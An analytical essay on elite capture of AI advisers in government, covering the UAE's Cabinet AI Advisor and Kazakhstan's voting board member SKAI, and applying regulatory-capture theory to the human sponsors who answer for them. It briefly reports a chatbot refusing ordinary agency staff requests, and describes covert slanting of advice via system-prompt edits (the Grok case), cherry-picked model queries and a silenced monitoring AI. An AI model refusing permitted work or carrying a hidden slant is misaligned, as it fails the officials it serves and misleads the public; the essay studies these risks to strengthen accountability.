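# Elite capture of AI advice in government, and how to hold its human sponsors accountable

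## AI advisers in government and the people who answer for them

An AI adviser is an artificial intelligence system that people who hold public power use for advice. A few have formal seats. The United Arab Emirates has announced one as an advisory member of its Cabinet, and Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund lists one as a voting member of its board of directors. Much more often, the adviser is a commercial chatbot that an official uses to research a question, draft a memo or summarise a file.

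Advice of either kind can come to serve the company that built the system, the official who controls it, or a small group with access to one of them. Capture occurs when people divert a public decision process, for a lasting period, from the public interest to a narrow interest that benefits them. Theories of capture grew out of the study of regulators. Elite capture is capture by people who already hold unusual wealth, office or access.

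Nobody can fine software, dismiss it for misconduct or vote it out, so safeguards against capture have to work through people. The most important of these is the human sponsor, the named person who answers for an AI adviser's purpose, set-up, continued use and removal. It is surprisingly hard to find out who sponsors the best-known AI advisers in government.

### What goes into the advice

Most current AI advisers run on a large language model, a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. In training, the developer adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts a vast body of text well. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which gives the model a specialism, a manner or a set of priorities. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's question and that the user usually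 doesn't see. Retrieved documents are texts, such as a cabinet's past decisions, that the surrounding software looks up in response to a question and gives to the model with it. In "agentic" systems, additional software lets the model split a goal into tasks, operate other programs and follow up over time.

Several organizations can shape an AI adviser's recommendation. A company may train the model, a contractor may fine-tune it, a ministry may write the system prompt, and a secretariat may choose its source documents. The minister who reads the recommendation sees only the finished text.

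### The UAE Cabinet

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the Cabinet, the Ministerial Development Council, and the boards of all federal entities and government companies from January 2026. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, the system would support these bodies' decisions, analyse them in real time and give technical advice. The UAE had already appointed the world's first minister of state for AI in 2017, according to The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member*. In April 2025 the Cabinet had also approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office, which the Dubai Media Office said would use AI to connect federal and local laws with court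 rulings and public services.

It is harder to establish how far the plan took effect. *National Artificial Intelligence System*, a page by the Abu Dhabi Media Office, describes the system in the present tense as an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards. This confirms its formal membership, but the page does not record what the system advised or whether any board took the advice.

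On 2 September 2026 the UAE Cabinet launched the Cabinet AI Advisor. The Dubai Media Office reported in *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* that the system's 32 specialised AI advisors assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each item before ministers, compare it with practice abroad and with national priorities, and make recommendations. Al Amir (2026), in *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*, described them as 32 AI assistants that work with ministers around the clock to follow up on decisions. The technology site tbreak (2026), drawing on press coverage, added that the software links new items to relevant past Cabinet decisions. At the same meeting, ministers approved a second system, for issuing Cabinet decisions with support from agentic AI and the Advisor. This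 system deserves as much attention as the first because it brings the technology close to the act of deciding.

The Dubai Media Office did not name the Advisor's developer, its underlying model or the official responsible for it. It also did not mention the National Artificial Intelligence System, so the Advisor could be that system under a new name, its successor or a separate product. The recommendations draw on "an approved set of inputs and sources", but the office did not disclose who approves the set and so influences every recommendation.

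Several people could plausibly answer for all this. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a vice president and deputy prime minister, chairs the Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development, formerly the Ministerial Development Council. Its remit is to review policy for the Cabinet and supervise plans to expand AI across federal work, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*. Omar Sultan Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, chairs an Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority that the prime minister approved in June 2026. It sets AI standards for federal entities and ensures that they comply, according to the Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing "AI" and Data Authority*. Each minister or agency head leads a team that brings agentic AI into their own organisation, under a framework set out in the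 Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*.

These responsibilities concern the spread of AI and the standards for it, but none is a duty to answer for a particular recommendation that the Cabinet received. Oversight is also circular, because the Authority reports directly to the Cabinet, which takes the advice, and the Ministerial Council supervises federal AI while using the Cabinet AI Advisor in its own work.

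People inside the UAE's AI programme have noticed the gap. Nine days after the launch, members of a national experts programme stressed that the Advisor would support ministers without replacing human decisions, according to Al Bayan's *خبراء إماراتيون* ("Emirati experts", 2026), a state news agency report. One of them, Sultan Al Raisi, who works on AI policy and regulation, said that AI's growing role in policymaking must come with clear rules on transparency, verification and accountability.

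The practice is spreading to the emirates. In September 2026, Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting using an agentic AI platform. The National reported that AI tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes" (*Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting*, 2026).

### SKAI, the adviser with a vote

Kazakhstan's case is better documented and legally more unusual. Samruk-Kazyna, the state's holding company, has about $96 billion in assets. The government is its sole shareholder and elects its board, which the prime minister chairs. The company's *Board of Directors* page lists eight members, including SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), and gives SKAI's joining date as 26 September 2025.

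The fund presented SKAI to the country's president a few days later. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) describes SKAI as the region's first digital independent board member with voting rights, built on a Kazakh language model, Alem LLM. SKAI analyses the fund's regulations and every board decision since 2008. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a company in the fund's portfolio and under the board's strategic oversight.

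SKAI does more than advise, because it has a vote. Directors can ignore a recommendation, but SKAI's vote counts towards the result whatever they think of it. Albania gave an AI system a higher title in 2025, when it made one called Diella a minister, but SKAI's one vote in eight is a defined share of formal power over a very large pool of public money. In practice, whoever sets up SKAI has influence over that share.

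It is unclear whether the vote is lawful. Yersain Ospanov, a Kazakh corporate lawyer, noted in *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (2025) that under Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, a board member "may only be a natural person". When an association of minority shareholders raised this with the fund, the fund cited its own special statute, under which the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. Ospanov argued that this provision settles who elects the members but creates no separate rule on who is eligible. The fund's reading might also allow companies to be directors, which Kazakh domestic law does not. He did not go as far as calling the appointment illegal, and focused on whether someone could later challenge decisions in which SKAI took part. Those decisions can include large asset transfers, share pricing and bond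 issues, and he advised investors to seek written assurances of compensation in case a court struck one down.

The procedural part of his argument matters most for accountability. Board members may not delegate their functions, but human operators must upload SKAI's documents, configure its participation and sign on its behalf when the board votes in writing. Ospanov noted that a court might see this as delegation. AI also has no legal capacity or liability in Kazakhstan, so SKAI could not owe damages for a loss its vote helped to cause. Responsibility would have to fall on people, but Samruk-Kazyna's board page identifies none of the operators. SKAI's status is also inconsistent across documents. The fund notified the stock exchange that SKAI was an independent director, while the board page lists it simply as a member and counts four independent directors, all human.

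The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025) is an official account of SKAI's first board meeting. Bektenov chaired the meeting and pressed the fund to carry out his instructions on supporting domestic producers. SKAI reported that purchases from these producers had risen 75% compared with the same nine months of the previous year, from 411 to 721 billion tenge, and would comfortably exceed the annual plan. The percentage matches the two totals, but another comparison in the same passage looks wrong because it gives 414 contracts with 516 producers for the earlier period, which would mean fewer contracts than suppliers. Either a press officer or SKAI may have made the error. The account does not name the person who should have caught it or record how SKAI voted.

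The same office said that SKAI's "independence" reduces the influence of human factors. That is a large claim for a system that the fund's management introduced and that works from the fund's own documents. The office also wrote that the fund had uploaded its board papers to SKAI and that SKAI "was trained accordingly". This leaves unclear whether the model was fine-tuned on the papers or retrieves them when it is used. An outsider can check a list of retrieved documents fairly easily, but the effects of fine-tuning are much harder to see.

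Fourteen months after SKAI took its seat, the president was still unhappy with the fund's governance. On 1 December 2026, as Kemelova (2026) reported in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*, he criticised ineffective boards and the fund's procurement, in which Samruk-Kazyna writes the rules, makes the purchases and checks compliance. It would be unfair to blame SKAI for problems much older than it is, but its first reported contribution was a set of upbeat procurement totals rather than a warning that the fund checks its own purchases. The fund also got a new chief executive that day. Nurlan Zhakupov, who held the post when SKAI arrived, had publicly championed it and was the closest it had to a visible sponsor.

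### Everyday use

Most AI advice reaches government through staff rather than through the formal seats that attract headlines. In August 2025 the US General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, secured very low prices for such use through its OneGov programme. OpenAI offered agencies ChatGPT and Anthropic offered them Claude, each at $1 for a year, and Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency. Agreements like these set who may use a product and at what price, but not who answers for the memos produced with it.

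The UAE is moving in the same direction by decree. Its federal framework includes training 80,000 employees, from ministers to new joiners, to use agentic AI tools. Circuit's *Abu Dhabi’s Inception42 installs AI agents across UAE government* (2026) reports that Inception42, a unit of the government-backed technology company G42, planned to begin installing AI agents across the federal government in the third quarter of 2026, with the goal of automating half of government operations within two years. Microsoft and Inception42 are also adding such agents to Microsoft's office software, a project that tbreak distinguished from the Cabinet AI Advisor.

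Ministers who sit with the Cabinet AI Advisor know that it is there, but AI can also shape advice without being announced or given a seat. Suppose an analyst asks a chatbot to summarize forty responses to a public consultation. The summary goes into a memo, someone cuts the memo to two paragraphs for a minister's folder, and the minister never learns that software determined which objections were kept. The developer trained the model and may have written part of the system prompt, the agency's technology office bought access, and the analyst typed the question. Each can honestly regard the advice as someone else's responsibility.

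### The human sponsor

Both kinds of use involve the same four parties. The developer is the company or agency that builds the model or the advisory system on top of it. The human sponsor decides what the system is for and whether it stays. The advised body, which may be a cabinet, a board, an agency or a single office, receives the advice and makes the decision. The public lives with the result. Voters in a democracy can remove the politicians who head an advised body, but they have no such power over a developer and can hardly put pressure on a sponsor whose name they do not know.

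The word "sponsor" comes from workplace identity management, the branch of computing that controls which users and programs can access an organisation's systems. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for managing AI agents' accounts, each agent identity must have at least one sponsor, a business representative accountable for the agent's purpose and for decisions on its access, renewal and removal. An agent identity may also have an owner, a technical administrator who handles its settings and credentials.

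The logic is sound, because the engineer who keeps an agent running may not know whether the organisation still needs it. But some details would work poorly in government. Microsoft allows a group to act as sponsor, which gives every member a sponsor's rights, and a single agent can have up to 100 sponsors. An employee who creates an agent without choosing a sponsor normally becomes its sponsor. A sponsor can disable an agent but cannot change its settings, and an owner can switch it back on. These rules suit a company that wants to clear out forgotten accounts, but a public inquiry into bad advice would need one identifiable person with enough control over the system to deserve the blame.

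"Sponsor" has no settled meaning in public law. British officials use "sponsor department" for the ministry that oversees a public body, a related use that refers to an institution rather than a person. The term "human sponsor" here therefore extends the Entra role to public office, with the stricter condition that the sponsor be a named individual, even where a team does the work. The official accounts of the UAE systems and SKAI do not identify anyone in that position.

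### Answering to whom

Naming a responsible person is of little use unless that person has to answer to somebody. The standard account of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, who in 2007 defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), Kun applied this account to AI and illustrated it with Magna Carta. Clause 61 set up a forum of twenty-five barons, let any four of them bring a complaint to the king, and backed the complaint with the threat of force. Kun insists that there is no accountability without a sanction. Like Bovens, he also thinks accountability affects future conduct, because officials who expect to be judged harshly tend to change course beforehand.

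For an AI adviser, the actor is the human sponsor, and the accountability forum might be a parliamentary committee, a court, an auditor or an inspectorate. The forum is at a disadvantage because the actor almost always knows more about what happened. AI adds a second gap, because the sponsor may know little about how the developer trained the model and so may be unable to explain the advice even when willing.

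SKAI's position shows how much accountability depends on the actor being a person. Samruk-Kazyna evaluates its board members every year, uses an outside consultant at least once every three years, and considers the results when deciding on re-election or early removal. A human director has reason to care about the evaluation because they can lose their seat and some of their reputation after a poor review. SKAI has no career or reputation to protect, and the staff who upload its papers and configure its participation are not reviewed in this process.

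## What the theory of regulatory capture says about advisers

Economists and political scientists developed the theory of regulatory capture to explain why an agency that oversees an industry may end up serving it. Much of the theory also applies to AI advisers. A human sponsor is in roughly the same position as an official who oversees a power company. The sponsor can learn things that their superiors do not know, and somebody may gain if the sponsor keeps quiet.

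### Small groups with large stakes

Economists long tended to treat regulation as a public remedy for market failures such as monopoly and pollution. Stigler (1971), in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His examples included state limits on truck weights and occupational licensing. The article has since become the standard reference for "regulatory capture", although the phrase does not appear in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

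Stigler built on the economist Mancur Olson's work on why some groups organise and others don't. Laffont and Tirole (1988) summarise the logic in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*: the smaller the group, the more each member has at stake, and the more reason each has to act. Suppose a change in purchasing rules gives one supplier $10 million a year and costs five million taxpayers $4 each, or $20 million in total. The supplier will pay for lawyers and lobbyists, but no taxpayer will give up an afternoon to save $4, so the change may well go through even though taxpayers lose twice what the supplier gains.

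An AI adviser makes it harder for taxpayers to object. They could read a purchasing rule, but to object to slanted advice they would have to know that a ministry used an AI adviser, obtain the recommendation, and work out what an unslanted system would have recommended. The small group that gains from the slant might be the developer, a company that sells alongside it, or the officials who write the system prompt.

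Stigler's account predicts too much capture if taken as a law. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, later allowed for officials who balance competing interests and do not always favour business. In ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022), Filippo Lancieri and Luigi Zingales find the core argument compelling but think the conclusion that regulation is worse than the problem it is meant to cure is true only in some cases. Stigler's argument explains who wants favours from government, but not why the superiors of officials who grant them don't notice.

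### Buying a supervisor's silence

*Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole 1985) explains why, using a model of three-tier organisations. An agent does the work, a supervisor watches the agent, and a principal relies on the supervisor's report. For example, a government relies on its defence department to watch a defence contractor, and a restaurant owner relies on a maître d' to watch a waiter.

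If the principal can see every payment, it can get honest reports cheaply by paying the supervisor a fixed salary whatever the report says, because the supervisor then has no reason to lie. Hidden payments between the agent and the supervisor undermine this arrangement, because a supervisor on a fixed salary loses nothing by selling the agent a favorable report. These payments can take forms other than money. Tirole cited the sociologist Michel Crozier, who studied a Paris accounting agency and the French state tobacco monopoly and found that foremen mostly sided with their workers, so managers struggled to learn what went on in the workshops.

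Laffont and Tirole applied the model to regulation. A monopoly has either low or high costs, and only the firm knows which. If Congress knew the firm's costs were low, it would leave the firm no excess profit, but it lacks the time and expertise to find out and depends on a regulatory agency. The agency sometimes finds proof that costs are low. It can show Congress the proof or say that it found nothing, but it cannot forge proof.

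A low-cost firm therefore gains an amount R from the agency's silence. The agency receives a reward s for handing over the proof, on top of the pay it would get anyway. If it stays silent it gives up s, so the firm has to give it hidden benefits worth at least s.

Hidden benefits are an inefficient way to pay someone. Both sides risk prosecution, an official would rather have cash than dinners of the same price, and many officials dislike acting against the public they serve. Laffont and Tirole represent all this with a single number, λ: to deliver a benefit worth $1 to the agency, the firm must spend $(1 + λ). Buying silence therefore costs the firm s(1 + λ), and it is not worth buying when that cost is at least as large as the gain. The condition for an honest report is:

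s(1 + λ) ≥ R, or equivalently s ≥ R/(1 + λ)

When λ = 1, a firm must spend two dollars to give the official one dollar of benefit. A firm that would gain $10 million from the official's silence can therefore deliver at most $5 million without losing money, so the reward for reporting must be at least $5 million. If the reward were only $4 million, the firm could spend $9 million to deliver $4.5 million in benefits. The official would then tell Congress that the search had found nothing, and would be $500,000 better off than if they had reported, while the firm would be $1 million better off.

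The condition leaves three ways to protect the report: raise the reward, reduce what the interested party gains from silence, or make hidden payments more costly.

| Situation | Gain from silence (R) | Cost of hidden payment (λ) | Smallest sufficient reward (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $10 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Smaller stake | $5 million | 1 | $2.5 million |
| Costlier hidden payment | $10 million | 4 | $2 million |
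| Both changes | $5 million | 4 | $1 million |

The principal pays a civil servant a $5 million reward only when proof turns up, so if that happens in one case out of twenty, the average cost is $250,000 a case. Both money and promotion count towards s. A sanction for concealment has the same effect as a reward for disclosure, as long as somebody can detect the concealment.

Laffont and Tirole focus mainly on reducing the firm's stake in what the agency reports. In their model, Congress does this by offering a contract closer to "cost-plus", in which the government reimburses the firm's costs. The firm's profit then depends less on the agency's report, so the firm gains less from the agency's silence. However, a firm that gets its costs back has little reason to cut them, which leads to waste. Tirole's later lecture, *The Internal Organization of Government* (1993), used the same reasoning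 to explain why bureaucracies follow rigid rules. A purchasing officer may have to accept the lowest bid because nobody trusts the officer's judgement of quality. Governments could similarly limit how much money or power depends on any one recommendation from an AI adviser, but they would lose some of the benefit of having the adviser.

Hidden payments are hard to deter because those not made in cash are difficult to prosecute. Laffont and Tirole regarded cash bribes as uncommon and the hope of a later job in the industry as much more pervasive. Personal friendships and an industry's willingness not to criticise the agency in public can also serve as payment.

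In the model, no bribe takes place when Congress sets the reward correctly, so the threat of capture is visible only in the rewards and blunter contracts Congress uses to prevent it. Tirole compared this to an iceberg, with actual collusion as the tip. A government in which nobody has caught a sponsor taking favours might therefore have honest sponsors, effective rules or undetected payments.

### The sponsor in the supervisor's place

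When the model is applied to an AI adviser, the human sponsor is the supervisor, the interested party is whoever gains from a slant in the advice, and the principal is the body that relies on the sponsor's reports. Suppose internal tests suggest that a ministry's adviser favours cloud services sold by its own developer. The sponsor can disclose the results or report that the tests raised no concerns. R is the business the developer would lose if the results came out.

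For a real sponsor, s is quite likely to be negative. A sponsor who reports the slant has to admit to putting a flawed system in front of ministers, and probably delays a project the government has already announced. If reporting leaves the sponsor worse off, the condition fails for any positive R, and the developer doesn't need to pay anything. A government that worries about bribery should therefore first ask what happens to the career of a sponsor who brings bad news.

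Ministers can also reward silence, and more easily than a developer can. A developer has to disguise its favours, but a minister can promote a loyal official openly, so λ for the minister is close to zero. If the same silence serves both, the reward for reporting must exceed what they can deliver together. In the starting case, the developer could deliver $5 million. A minister who would offer advancement worth $3 million to avoid embarrassment raises that threshold to $8 million.

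Laffont and Tirole found a related effect when they added a second interest group. In one version of their model, the firm's output pollutes, and local environmentalists want the firm to produce less. Both groups push the agency to withhold information from Congress, though one would expect their influence to cancel out. The firm keeps its profit if Congress remains ignorant, and the environmentalists benefit because an ill-informed Congress orders less output.

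By the same reasoning, a group that wants information released has little power over a supervising agency, because the agency can help its friends only by withholding information. In Tirole's example, environmentalists may pay an agency to hide the fact that a polluting project is profitable, but they have no reason to hide the low cost of a project that cleans up pollution. A rival cloud company that loses sales to slanted advice likewise can't gain from the sponsor's silence, so it is a natural source of complaints and worth listening to, even though its motives are commercial.

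The analogy fails in several places, some of which affect how a government should design the sponsor's job. Laffont and Tirole assume that the agency can hide proof but never invent it, but a sponsor who designs the tests can choose questions on which the adviser does well and publish an excellent but worthless result. Tirole considered such a case in 1985, in which a supervisor inspects a sample of a worker's output and can understate the number of faulty pieces. If the principal sees only the delivery and the supervisor's report, and the supervisor and worker can make side deals, the principal does better not to hire a supervisor at any salary. Paying a sponsor for honesty therefore makes sense only if someone else can repeat the tests.

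The model also assumes a fixed chance that the agency finds proof, as if this depended only on its budget. But a sponsor can choose not to look. A sponsor who searched honestly and found nothing may then file the same report as one who deliberately avoided finding anything, and rewards for disclosing flaws do little unless sponsors also have a duty to search for them.

The theory's least applicable assumption is that the principal is benevolent. Laffont and Tirole assume that Congress maximises social welfare, and concede that this is "clearly an oversimplification". In cases of elite capture, the cabinet that receives the advice may itself gain from the slant, and a sponsor rewarded by the cabinet will then learn to protect it. For legislatures, Laffont and Tirole suggest treating the agency and its congressional oversight committee as one coalition, and the rest of Congress as the principal.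 The equivalent for an AI adviser would be to treat the minister and the sponsor together as the supervisor, and require them to answer to a parliament, a court or an auditor. It is hard to say who that outside body would be in the UAE, where oversight leads back to the Cabinet.

Replacing the sponsor with a second AI system that monitors the first would not solve the problem, because s would have no effect on software. Someone with access to the second system's instructions could also silence it with a single change, instead of paying for each favourable report. The monitoring system might still be useful, but a person would have to answer for it.

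### Capture without payment

In the models above, the supervisor knows something and has a reason to hide it. Officials can also serve a narrow interest because they never learn the relevant fact, or because they have come to see the matter the way the interested party does.

In 2010 Wendy Wagner, an American legal scholar, called the former possibility "information capture". American agencies that write rules must consider the comments they receive, and a party that fails to raise a point may be unable to raise it later in court. Companies therefore have reason to submit everything, in as much technical detail as they can afford. Officials struggle to process it all, and groups with small budgets drop out because they can't follow the argument. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a study of corporate influence on American AI policy, distinguishes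 such overload, which doesn't require lying, from "information management", in which companies withhold information, share it selectively or mislead. Either can leave officials dependent on the companies they oversee, and von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that the danger is greatest where a regulator can't independently check what it is told.

In terms of Laffont and Tirole's model, overload lowers the chance that the supervisor finds proof. A developer could send a sponsor thousands of pages of accurate documentation about an AI model and still leave the sponsor unable to say whether the model favours certain suppliers. The developer would then not need to buy the sponsor's silence, because the sponsor would have nothing to report.

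AI advisers could relieve overload or make it worse. A ministry can use one to summarise ten thousand comments on a proposed rule, which may make small groups' objections more likely to be noticed. But whoever decides how the system summarises the comments has the influence that Wagner attributed to those who can afford to write them. The advisers also produce a lot of text. UAE ministers who receive the Cabinet AI Advisor's four impact assessments for every agenda item may check less of the reasoning than they did when a civil servant sent them two pages. This is speculation, since no one has published data on what those ministers read.

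The legal scholar James Kwak proposed the other mechanism, cultural capture, in 2013. In Wei and colleagues' summary, officials are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as members of their own group, people with higher social or intellectual status, or people in their social networks. Carpenter and Moss add in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), which includes Kwak's chapter, that officials may not realise how much this has shaped their behaviour.

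A sponsor is exposed to all of this. Governments will often choose sponsors with technical backgrounds, who may have trained alongside the developer's engineers and may admire what the company has built. Once the system is running, the sponsor probably speaks to the developer's staff every week and hardly ever to the citizens affected by the advice. Bribery laws have no effect because nobody pays anything, and a larger reward for reporting problems won't help a sponsor who sincerely sees none. Having someone from a different background examine the same evidence would help more, as would limiting how long one person works with one developer.

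It is less clear whether an AI adviser can itself culturally capture the officials who use it, because Kwak wrote about relations between people. Status is the most likely route, since some officials consider these systems especially impartial, as the Kazakh prime minister's office did with SKAI. An official who shares that view will presumably question SKAI less than they would a human director with an obvious stake. Whoever configures SKAI therefore gains some authority from its reputation for impartiality. This argument extends Kwak's theory and is not a finding from it.

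### Local elites and central systems

Stigler's small groups were mostly industries. The economists Pranab Bardhan and Dilip Mookherjee studied capture by local elites, such as large landowners, while examining whether poor countries should move power from national to local government. People have worried since James Madison's essays in the *Federalist Papers* that a dominant group can take over a small community more easily than a large one.

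In *Capture and Governance at Local and National Levels* (2000), Bardhan and Mookherjee modelled two parties that compete for votes. Informed voters respond to policy, while campaign spending can sway uninformed voters, so parties favour the elites who pay for campaigns. Capture is worse where more voters are uninformed and where the elite is better at acting together. This may make local government more prone to capture, since local voters may know less about politics and a national elite may have more trouble getting its members to contribute. But other factors, such as how closely the parties compete, can have the opposite effect. Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that theory alone can't settle which level is more prone to capture, and that the answer depends on the place.

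This affects whether a country should have one AI adviser or many. With a single national system, a developer or minister who slants it can influence every office at once, but journalists, opposition parties and auditors have only one system to watch. A town that buys its own adviser puts fewer decisions at risk, but it may have nobody on staff who can question the supplier, and no local newspaper to notice if the advice on land permits keeps favouring one family. A common national system with local settings could combine the weaknesses of both, because a local elite might control the settings while the national sponsor assumes the town is checking them.

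### What would count as proof

All these mechanisms are plausible, so it is easy to assume capture wherever a powerful company does well. Carpenter and Moss think scholars and commentators have done this for decades. They define regulatory capture as the consistent or repeated direction of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". As proof, they want an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, evidence that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and evidence that the industry acted deliberately, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

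In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote a letter advising a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to take the railroads' view more and more as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only what one potentially interested observer predicted. Similarly, a leaked sales presentation in which an AI developer boasts of its influence over a ministry would establish a motive and perhaps an attempt, but it would not show that any decision changed.

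Carpenter and Moss are equally strict about arguments from who benefits. Stigler had proposed that scholars infer the true purpose of a regulation from its actual effects. The economist Roger Noll replied that every public policy redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to succeed. Any recommendation by an AI adviser will also leave somebody better off. Carpenter and Moss also criticise an inference by the economist W. Kip Viscusi. He noted that large textile firms stopped seeking changes to workplace limits on cotton dust once they had complied, and concluded that the firms valued the rules as a barrier to new competitors. Inertia, a legislature that rarely changes anything, or public support for the rules could also explain the stability. If a ministry renews its AI adviser every year, the developer may have captured the ministry, but the ministry may also find switching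 troublesome or think the adviser is good.

The same standard applies to cultural capture, which Carpenter and Moss recognise only where firms deliberately shaped the intellectual climate for their own benefit at the public's expense. They accept that this standard may miss real cases, but think false diagnoses are much more common at present. Their view is reasonable for American agencies with decades of public records, but AI advisers have produced very few such records so far, so missed cases may be the bigger danger.

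Carpenter and Moss also separate capture by its severity. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or replaced the regulation. An AI adviser that slightly favours one supplier may still give better advice than overworked staff would without it, in which case the sponsor should keep it and correct the bias. Capture can also be "corrosive", where firms use their influence to weaken rules that bind them. This matters whenever an AI adviser comments on AI policy, because its developer is one of the companies that would benefit from a weaker rule.

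An investigator looking into the ministry whose adviser seems to favour its developer's cloud services would first need an account of the public interest. This could come from the tender's published criteria, as applied by a panel that does not know the bidders' names. The investigator would then have to show that the adviser repeatedly ranked the developer above where the panel put it, and that the ministry's awards moved in the same direction. Slanted advice that officials ignore may be a warning, but it has not changed any decision. The investigator would also need evidence that someone who stood to gain had arranged the slant, for instance by changing the system prompt shortly before the rankings shifted.

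Intent is harder to establish for an AI adviser than for a lobbyist. A model might favour a company because the text it learned from often praises that company. The public would lose as much as it would from capture, even though nobody had captured the model. The remedy should therefore depend on what the investigator can prove. Evidence of a persistent slant is enough for a sponsor to suspend the adviser, whatever the cause, but accusing a developer or an official of capture requires meeting the full standard. On the public record, the evidence on SKAI and the UAE's systems falls far short of that standard, because no one outside has been able to compare their advice with the decisions that followed. Even that comparison could show only that the advice favoured a company. To prove that someone intended this, an investigator would also need dated records of changes to the model, its instructions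 and its source documents.

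## Tracing where a narrow interest can enter the advice

Dated records can show who slanted an AI adviser, but only if someone decided beforehand which changes to record. Safeguard designers should therefore start by listing the points where a person could tilt the advice. The six most important are the choice of model, its training, the system prompt, the retrieved documents, the wording of the question, and the selection of what reaches the decision-maker. For each point, designers need to know who could tilt the advice, how much money or effort it would take, and who would notice. Where real examples are lacking, this section uses an imaginary transport ministry that has an AI adviser compare ways of maintaining its roads.

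A government needs many such lists. American federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 "high-impact" ones, according to *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026). Caputo argues that outsiders can't review or punish a government action unless they can tell which official or institution was responsible for it. With an AI adviser, a different official or institution may be responsible at each of the six points.

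### The choice of model

A ministry's purchasing staff usually choose the model, and the sponsor or the minister can influence the shortlist. The choice of version also matters. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some staff requests, because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version rather than one tailored to government. Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix this, and nothing on record suggests malice, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

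A sponsor can also ask several models and pass on only a convenient answer. Suppose the transport ministry's sponsor wants a private company to maintain the roads, and asks five models to compare private with public maintenance. If each model has a 30% chance of recommending the private company, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If the sponsor tries four wordings of the question on each model, the chance of at least one convenient answer in twenty attempts is above 99%. These figures assume that the answers are independent. Real models resemble each other, so the true chances would be lower, but running the queries costs almost nothing and the sponsor doesn't have to tamper with anything. A minister who sees only the chosen answer has no way of knowing about the other nineteen.

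A ministry may also have less choice of AI models than it thinks. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) points out that Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon all offer Claude within products that US agencies use widely. An agency that consults two of these products for independent opinions might be asking the same model twice. The British government built its own tool, Consult, to sort responses to public consultations, but the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*.

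Goodwin and Salem are more worried that purchasing contracts will settle questions that legislation or public rule-making used to settle, because how officials configure an AI system increasingly determines policy in practice. They want the civil service to develop its own AI tools, especially for national security. That would reduce a company's influence over the advice, but officials who answer to ministers would then control the training. If the danger is capture by people in office, a government-built model could be worse than a commercial one unless somebody outside the government can inspect it.

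### Training and fine-tuning

The developer controls training, and a contractor may add fine-tuning. Few organisations can afford to train a leading model from scratch, but fine-tuning an existing one is far cheaper. Nobody can detect a slant by inspecting the billions of numbers inside a model, so a buyer has to look for it in the model's answers. A slant introduced by the developer reaches every customer at once, which makes it the most valuable kind to a company with something to sell.

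Some evidence suggests that models reflect where they come from. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), by Maarten Buyl and colleagues, measured how favourably a range of models described prominent and controversial political figures in English and Chinese. Western and non-Western models disagreed about people involved in geopolitical conflicts, Western models differed among themselves, and the same model could judge a person differently in the two languages. The title slightly overstates the results, because a model can pick up a region's outlook from its training text without its developer intending it. Developers have also replaced the models in the study several times since, so a ministry would do better to repeat the method on its own AI adviser than to rely on the study's rankings.

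In early 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, named Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation. xAI later admitted that someone had changed Grok's system prompt to shield the two men from this charge, and attributed the change to an employee who had come from OpenAI. Yet in tests that April, Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) took this as a sign that xAI might be steering the chatbot by other means, such as fine-tuning. The suspicion is reasonable, but a routine model update or different search results might have had the same effect, and no outsider could check which explanation was right.

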